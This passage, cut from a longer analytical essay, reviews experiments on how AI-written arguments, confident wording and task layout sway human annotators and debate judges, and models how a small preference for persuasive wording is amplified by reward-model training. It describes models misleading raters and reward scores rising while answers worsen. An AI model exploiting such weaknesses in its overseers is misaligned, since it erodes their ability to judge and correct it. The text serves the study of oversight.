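| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy more than the paid humans did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its misleading ones lowered it by 15.1, but people working alone already got 70 percent right, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. Relative to the available room, misleading arguments were only about half to two-thirds as effective as truthful ones. Claude corrected a net 41 percent of the answers that people would have gotten wrong alone, and led people to get wrong 22 percent of those they would have gotten right. The figures were 26 and 11 percent for human partners, and 34 and 23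 percent for another model, DeepSeek v3, in a follow-up.

That advantage for the truth may depend on how much people already know. These quiz takers knew something, since they scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who recognizes part of a correct explanation can use it to tell a good argument from a bad one, but both may seem equally convincing to a person who knows nothing about the subject.

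Liu and colleagues used several types of question, such as trivia and forecasts, but did not choose them to differ in familiarity or compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. Their data could support a rough comparison, because the people working alone gave about 33 answers to each of the 54 questions, enough to sort the questions roughly by difficulty. If people are easier to mislead on unfamiliar material, Claude's wrong arguments should have turned a larger share of correct answers into wrong ones on the hard questions. However, difficulty is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because people also get questions wrong when they are familiar with a popular mistake.

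Quiz takers also followed Claude's wrong advice less often with practice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to follow its right advice did not clearly fall. After people had stayed confident of the correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6. Catching the model in a mistake apparently made them trust it less, which would not happen to an annotator who never knows enough to catch one.

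### Longer and more confident answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether an answer's length and expressed confidence influence people who can't judge its substance. They showed 301 Americans a model's answers to exam questions or trivia and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the main comparison, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. With GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

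People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this skill as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The average was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only a statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

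People also gave much lower ratings to answers that began by admitting doubt than to answers that claimed to be sure. This can be useful if the stated confidence is honest. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people reading ordinary explanations. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments improved. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell people which answer is right.

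#### Whether knowledge helped

This is one of the few studies that compared stronger and weaker participants. At the end of the study, people estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each topic, and the researchers compared those who expected to get more than half right with those who expected less. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the more confident group told right answers from wrong ones 60.0 percent of the time and the less confident group 57.9 percent. The difference was not significant, and experiments with a second model found no effect either.

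The result is weak evidence against the idea that annotators judge answers better on subjects they know. Few of these people seem to have known any of the subjects well. Their median self-rating ranged from 30 to 45 percent depending on the topic, on questions where guessing would score 25 percent. They also rated themselves after the experiment, when a long run of hard questions may have lowered their opinion of their knowledge. Finally, the comparison measures how accurately people judged, not how far the explanations swayed them, so it does not show whether a long explanation on a physics question impresses a physicist less than it impresses a historian.

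With so little knowledge, these participants would not have answered more accurately by overruling the model more often. They agreed with its answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

#### Assertive wording and missed errors

Accepting a persuasive answer is most harmful when an annotator's job is to find mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive when writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

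| Style | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 or 60 texts in each style, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. They were also testing their own hypothesis, which could have biased their checks. The crowdworkers' figures come from about 300 texts in each style, before refusals were removed. Crowdworkers marked about three times as many errors in cautious texts as in assertive ones, and that gap would remain even if all styles had contained equally many errors.

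They missed these errors even though the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Being able to look things up may not help much if people see no reason to doubt an assertive text. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a task with more safeguards, in which raters could do online research, consult an AI fact-checker when one was available, and skip sentences they could not confidently assess. Skipping unfamiliar material prevents judgments that might otherwise rest on style alone, but the instructions asked raters to avoid skipping where they could.

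Assertive texts also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better texts may simply seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which its developers trained intensively on human approval, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. More generally, training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

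Newer evidence on confident wording is weaker. Liu and colleagues counted words such as "absolutely" and "completely" in the quiz conversations. Claude used them more often than human partners did, and people were more likely to follow partners who used them often. But in their fullest analysis, these words accounted for less than a fifth of Claude's persuasive advantage over humans. DeepSeek v3 used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. Confident wording probably helps, but most of a model's persuasiveness must come from something else.

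Neither of these studies compared familiar with unfamiliar topics. Hosking and colleagues used everyday material, such as a recipe for sloe gin, so people may overlook errors in assertive text even on nontechnical topics.

### The layout of the task

Judgments can also change when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The study randomly assigned the annotators to five groups that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Everyone read the same definitions, and each group as a whole labeled the same 3,000 tweets.

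| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

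The rates differ by up to 7 percentage points, about twice the average effect of American campaigns on ballot-measure votes. Tiredness may explain part of this, since annotators who went through all their tweets twice found less of whichever kind they looked for second. Models trained on labels from the single screen were the worst at recognizing offensive language, though not by much.

Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts that the order of questions matters. But the study tested only one kind of material, and most people have some idea of what counts as offensive. Labels can therefore be unstable even on subjects that are familiar to annotators.

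Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which questions about opinions were more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts. Technical answers are matters of fact, so annotators might judge them more steadily than opinions, provided they know the facts. Someone who can't tell whether a proof is valid has to give something closer to an impression, and may be as easily influenced as someone giving an opinion. Researchers could test this by having mathematicians and non-mathematicians rate the same proofs in two layouts.

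### Explanations that are wrong

In Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims that other people had written to be hard to check were true or false. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw either passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of why it judged the claim true or false, both, or two explanations arguing opposite sides. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right conclusion, which it did for 78 percent of them.

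| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Correct explanations helped people more than the passages did, and in less than half the time. Wrong explanations made people less accurate than seeing the claim alone. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35 to 43 percent, an increase that could be chance, even though people spent extra time reading them. Giving annotators sources alongside a model's answer may therefore not protect them from being misled when the answer is wrong.

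Showing both sides instead of a single explanation raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the single explanation is right less than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were right more often than that, so people made fewer mistakes overall with one explanation. A company that uses annotators mainly to catch the model's errors might still prefer to show both sides. All these figures are approximate because each group had only 16 people.

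#### What people said about their own knowledge

People's comments give some support to the idea that ignorance makes them easy to persuade. People commonly said they trusted ChatGPT's explanation because they knew nothing about the topic. But knowing a little could also mislead them. In almost half of the cases where people rejected a correct explanation, they relied on personal knowledge or a guess. One person accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour.

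Both reactions fit the averaging model, in which false considerations count as much as true ones. People who know a little about a subject may therefore resist both wrong and right answers. However, people's comments about their own reasons are weak evidence. Si and colleagues used only hard claims and did not measure how much people knew about each topic, a factor they say could affect their conclusions.

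### Two models arguing opposite answers

Showing both sides is a simple version of debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. The hope is that a falsehood is harder to defend when a capable opponent points out its weaknesses.

An example with invented weights shows why hearing two opposing advisers might work better than hearing one. Suppose a judge's position is the weighted average of the considerations they hold, where 100 means certainty about the right answer and 0 means certainty about the wrong one. The judge starts with two considerations averaging 50. An honest adviser adds two reasons at 100, which count one and a half times as much as ordinary ones because they withstand scrutiny. A dishonest adviser adds two ordinary reasons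 at 0. The judge ends at 80 after hearing only the honest adviser and at 25 after hearing only the dishonest one. A single adviser therefore moves the judge nearly as far in the wrong direction as in the right one, and if each is equally likely, the average is 52.5, hardly better than before. A judge who hears both ends at 57.

In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and had to convince the judge of what it said. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long texts, and people without access to the text reached up to 88 percent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Results are less consistent when there is no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites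 a 2024 study in which debate did not reliably beat letting judges answer directly, and a 2026 study in which it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognizing right answers. Annotators rating technical answers may often be in this situation, where the model's advantage is general knowledge rather than a hidden text.

#### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short rounds. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. The five experiments had 507 judges in total. In the main debate experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy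 went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within what chance could produce.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the percentages suggest that it is based on only about 92 people. They started below the 50 percent that guessing would give. If some of them were guessing and had bad luck, their accuracy would have risen when they answered again even without a debate. Their final accuracy is not clearly better than chance or than the 48.8 percent accuracy of people who had a single adviser. So the experiment is moderate evidence that debate corrects people on unfamiliar subjects, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

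In the same study, people who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone, so a company could give less weight to uncertain ratings. The majority vote of several judges was right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the question with one another did not improve accuracy further.

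All ten subjects were unfamiliar, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted the same adviser or gained less from debate on familiar subjects. Carro and colleagues reported that judges who began with less confidence gained about 4 points more from debate than more confident judges, but the difference was not significant.

#### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues studied COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm views. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were skeptical of it. These judges rated the truth of specific claims, for example about how well cloth masks work compared with surgical ones, before and after an exchange with AI. They questioned two debaters in half of the 896 sessions and a single adviser in the other half. The single adviser was about equally likely to argue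 for the right or the wrong answer. The model in every role was GPT-4o. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

| Judges' general view | Single adviser: before and after | Debate: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% to 56% | 64% to 71% |
| Skeptical | 59% to 64% | 62% to 69% |
| All | 61% to 60% | 63% to 70% |

As with the little-known subjects, debate improved accuracy but a single adviser did not. The adviser's average effect was small, but it changed many judges' answers. When it argued for the truth, 75 percent of judges who had started with the wrong answer switched, and when it argued for a falsehood, 51 percent of those who had started with the right answer did. People were thus fairly easy to persuade even on one of the most heavily argued subjects of recent years. As in the quiz, truthful arguments worked better than false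 ones, but not by enough to make a single adviser safe.

Judges with mainstream views were misled more often than skeptics, in 61 percent of such cases compared with 39 percent. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on COVID-19 also distrust confident explanations from an AI. But both groups had settled views, so comparing them doesn't show how often people without settled views would be misled.

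#### More and less confident judges

The more useful comparison is between claims judges felt sure about and claims they didn't. Before each exchange, judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Rahman and colleagues report how often judges at each confidence level changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Those rates and the totals are enough to work out the numbers in the table.

| Format and initial confidence | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after | Changed their answer |
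|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, low (under 40) | 55 | 49% | 56% | 47% |
| Single adviser, moderate (40 to 70) | 158 | 55% | 56% | 41% |
| Single adviser, high (over 70) | 235 | 69% | 63% | 31% |
| Debate, low | 60 | 57% | 77% | 33% |
| Debate, moderate | 159 | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Debate, high | 229 | 70% | 71% | 19% |

In both formats, judges with low confidence changed their answers more often than judges with high confidence, as the averaging model predicts. With a single adviser, judges switched from right to wrong on 41 percent of their low-confidence right answers and 27 percent of their high-confidence ones. That supports the claim, but the low-confidence group contains only 27 right answers, so the difference could be chance. The difference in how often judges changed their answers in either direction is only slightly more certain, and treating the sessions as independent overstates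 that certainty because each judge took part in several.

The less confident judges changed their answers more often, but this didn't make them less accurate overall. A single adviser corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 42 percent for confident judges, so their accuracy rose slightly while that of confident judges fell. In debates, their accuracy rose by 20 points, compared with 1 point for confident judges, and chance doesn't easily explain a gap that large. Judges without a firm opinion therefore seem easier to mislead with a single argument, but they also seem to benefit more from hearing a debate.

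This experiment comes closer than the others to comparing open-minded judges with entrenched ones, but it doesn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Everyone had heard of COVID-19, and someone can know a lot about a disease and still be unsure about one claim. The researchers also didn't assign confidence at random. Judges may have felt less sure about claims with complicated evidence, and a debate might help any judge more on those claims.

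Comparing these results with those of Carro and colleagues does not fill the gap. The single adviser left average accuracy almost unchanged in both experiments, but one experiment used GPT-4o with people who had strong views, and the other used a much newer model with people who knew little. A proper test would give the same judges the same adviser on both kinds of subject, measure their knowledge beforehand, and count how many right answers the adviser turned into wrong ones. It should also include debates, since the less confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment gained the most from hearing both sides.

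## How far an annotator resembles a voter

Until someone runs such a test, predictions about annotators depend on which existing experiments most resemble their work. The table compares a voter in an American general election with an annotator who rates answers to technical questions.

| | Voter | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Party cue | Printed on the ballot | None, unless the question is political |
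| Prior opinion | Usually | Often none |
| Opposing arguments | Weeks of them | Only those in the other answer, if there is one |
| Attention to the message | Optional | Part of the job |
| Delay before the judgment | Days or months | Minutes |
| Instructions on how to judge | None | Written guidelines |
| Penalty for carelessness | Almost none | Lost pay or dismissal |
| Looking things up | Possible, but few bother | Often part of the job |
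| Knowledge of the subject | The general public's | Anything from a layperson's to a specialist's |

The differences listed up to and including the delay should make annotators easier to persuade than voters, while those listed after it should mostly make them harder.

### Closer to a survey than to election day

Annotators read a text because someone pays them to, and they record a judgment within minutes, much like participants in a survey experiment. Both conditions matter a great deal to persuasion, since eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had far less effect than one open conversation, and the effects of early campaign contact faded. A developer stores an annotator's choice before the text's effect can fade.

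Voters contacted early in a campaign also resemble annotators because they have not yet heard much from either side, though they still have party labels to guide them. The effects measured in survey experiments and early in a campaign are therefore a better starting point for an estimate than the effects on election day votes.

That estimate should be lowered for annotators, however, because experiments on voters usually compare people who received a message with people who received none, while an annotator who compares two answers reads two messages. If a forceful answer would move the annotator 7 points and a plain one 4, the forceful wording adds only 3 points. Two answers from the same model may be about equally persuasive, in which case wording hardly affects the choice.

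Some annotators also have a party to follow. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected a crowd's preferences between answers to contested prompts, along with explicit criteria that show why people preferred an answer. The findings about voters probably apply better to such questions. The criteria could also help a developer tell whether people liked an answer's position or its wording.

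### Guidelines, checks and expertise

Written guidelines can give annotators a standard, much as a party label does for voters. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Writing the summary should help, because it makes them decide what a good reply must do. They also check that replies are not sycophantic. But under the guide, replies should also have "a style that is clear, natural and appropriately warm", so an annotator who follows it will reward some of the qualities that make a text persuasive.

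Instructions can also direct annotators' attention to mistakes. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which presents a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, found that annotators comparing two answers agreed with each other more often when told to focus on major errors and omissions. Annotators who overlook the same error also agree, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

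Annotators vary widely in how carefully they work. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional annotators each made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. They could use any tools to check facts, and the project assigned prompts partly by expertise. Two people labeled each prompt independently and settled disagreements by the guidelines rather than by personal judgment. Few voters study a leaflet that closely. By contrast, a contractor interviewed for bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a client had drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when people ran over. If checking a claim costs annotators money, they have a reason to rely on their first impression.

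Paying people for accuracy also requires knowing which answer is right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tests a common solution, hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. In the experiment, each annotator completed nine tasks, including two golden questions. For these, the researchers chose pairs of answers for which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 99.99 percent. Questions this easy can catch inattentive annotators, but not those who read carefully and still fall for a subtle error. Because a reward model helped to choose the questions, they may also favor annotators whose judgments match its scores.

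The format of the task may offer more protection. In Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench*, lawyers judged legal documents that researchers had generated at three quality levels. When the lawyers chose the better of two documents, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. When they scored documents against written criteria, the correlation was only 0.150, and the work took more than twice as long. Experts who see two documents together can evidently recognize a real difference in quality. But the experiment doesn't show what they do when the documents are equally good, or when the worse one is better written.

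Expertise should help most of all. In Gold (2026), *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, emergency physician Alice Chiao describes stepping in when a model's medical answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Under the averaging model, one confident paragraph should have little effect on her because she has many considerations on these questions. But she also says the model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of, and on those she may have few considerations.

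This will happen more often as models improve. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, describes a mathematician who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of how to build reward models, notes that annotators may not be experts in every kind of math and coding problem. Even a specialist who knows a field thoroughly can be new to the particular argument they are judging.

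### Who judges AI outputs in 2026

The largest AI developers still have ordinary workers choose between answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training material. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Other contractors review their work, partly to catch people who break the rules by using AI. One person who had worked for several companies admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices are a poor defense against persuasion because they reduce the influence of good answers as well as good wording.

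A growing share of the work goes to specialists. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Dagens PS reports that simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and that licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance earn $75 to $200.

Many of these specialists write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for a good answer, instead of picking the answer they like better. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by the American journalist Josh Dzieza, explains why. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers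 began paying professionals to write rubrics. This is a journalist's account rather than an experiment, but it suggests that the industry itself found human approval too easy to win with style.

A rubric limits how much a response's wording can affect an annotator's judgment, especially when the criteria are specific. Wording can have little effect on a criterion like "Tells the parents of a two-month-old with a fever to seek medical help at once", but it can matter much more for "Explains the risks clearly".

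Software now does much of the grading. RAND, a research institute, found that in several cases an AI grader with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. According to the data company Toloka, Anthropic also uses written principles to help generate preference rankings, so AI feedback replaces some human choices.

AI graders don't remove the problem entirely, because some are trained on human ratings. Arena, a website where the public compares models' answers and votes on them, trained a reward model on millions of these votes. The reward model predicts people's preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than leading general-purpose models, so it probably also reproduces any preference people have for persuasive wording. AI graders can also have weaknesses of their own. Researchers at Scale Labs report that when a model trains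 against an AI grader with a rubric, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse.

| Who or what judges | Typical task | Does persuasion matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Lay workers | Choose the better of two replies | Yes, especially on subjects they can't check |
| Specialists | Choose the better of two professional documents | Yes, but less on points they know well |
| Specialists with a rubric | Check an answer against a list | Mainly where criteria are vague |
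| AI graders | Score answers in large numbers | Indirectly, if they learned from human ratings |
| Automatic checks | Run code | No |

These changes narrow the argument mainly to open-ended explanations and advice, where a person judges the answer as a whole but cannot verify its substance. The argument applies only weakly to ratings made with precise rubrics, and it does not apply to code that a developer judges only by running it.

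It is hard to say how much of training this covers. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, a manager at the data company Scale AI says that more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of this work is building simulated websites where models practice tasks. But "reinforcement learning" can also mean experts grading answers, as it does in Gold's article, so the figure doesn't measure how far automatic checks have replaced people.

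### What a 55 percent preference teaches a reward model

Where human choices do feed into training, even a weak preference for persuasive wording can matter. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It is the logistic formula from the beginning. Solving it for the gap between two answers' scores gives

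r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins and ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is called the log-odds.

If annotators choose the more persuasively worded of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A preference of this size is plausible, since contact early in a campaign had an effect of about 5 points when researchers measured it immediately. However, no experiment on annotators has established it.

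Even a small bias does not average out over a large dataset the way random errors do if it consistently favors the same kind of answer. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 comparisons, this is about 5 points, so 55 percent could easily be chance. With 100,000, it is about 0.16 points, and 55 percent is more than thirty standard errors from an even split. With more data, the reward model therefore learns more reliably to give persuasive wording a higher score.

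Real comparisons are not fully independent because each annotator makes many of them, and some people care about style more than others. If 1,000 annotators made 100 choices each, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two choices by the same person, the standard error would rise to about 0.38 points, which is still far too small to obscure the preference.

Asking several people to judge each pair of answers doesn't remove a preference for the persuasive one either. If three annotators each choose the persuasive answer 55 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority chooses it 57.5 percent of the time. Majority voting strengthens any preference that people share, including a preference for correct answers.

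Existing datasets are large enough for the effect of wording to matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons from specialist annotators, and Arena's dataset has millions. Only some of these comparisons are between equally good answers, but a reward model can also learn the effect of wording from unequal pairs, as long as wording and quality vary separately. Reward models do learn superficial features. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, models trained on a mixture of conflicting preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as the format of the text.

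A large dataset also makes it easier to correct a bias the developer can identify. Length and formatting are easy to measure, so a developer can estimate how much they affect people's choices and subtract the effect. Persuasiveness is harder to separate from quality, because a clear explanation with good evidence is both more persuasive and better.

### When being right outweighs sounding right

A reward model also learns real differences in quality from annotators' choices, and these may have a much larger effect than persuasive wording. If annotators choose a right answer over an equally well-worded wrong one 80 percent of the time, being right adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, to the score, about seven times as much as persuasive wording adds. The table shows what happens when a plainly worded right answer is compared with a persuasively worded wrong one, assuming that the two effects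 are additive.

| Right answer wins with equal wording | Score for being right | Right answer wins against persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 47% |

Persuasive wording puts the right answer at very little disadvantage when annotators can usually recognize it. The reward model scores the wrong answer higher only when annotators do barely better than guessing.

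Training can magnify these differences. Developers often penalize a language model for departing from its earlier behavior. If the penalty has a weight of β, training that best balances score against penalty multiplies the odds of a given kind of answer by e^(score advantage/β). With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7, so wording that the model originally used half the time would appear in 88 percent of its answers. An advantage of 1.39 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about a million. A model that can produce both right and wrong answers would then almost always give right ones. Its answers would usually be persuasive as well, but this does little harm when they are right.

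The outcome is worse if annotators recognize the right answer only 52 percent of the time, because training roughly doubles the odds of a right answer but still multiplies the odds of persuasive wording by 7.

Some raters do struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, raters scored a right answer above a wrong one only 54 to 57 percent of the time. If they were comparing two answers, those rates would mean that being right adds 0.16 to 0.28 to the log-odds of being chosen, about the same as the persuasive wording in the example. But these raters were not specialists, and they saw one answer at a time.

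The calculation also assumes that persuasive wording has the same effect, 0.20, for every topic. If people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar questions, the effect is larger for topics annotators know little about, where being right also has less influence on their judgments.
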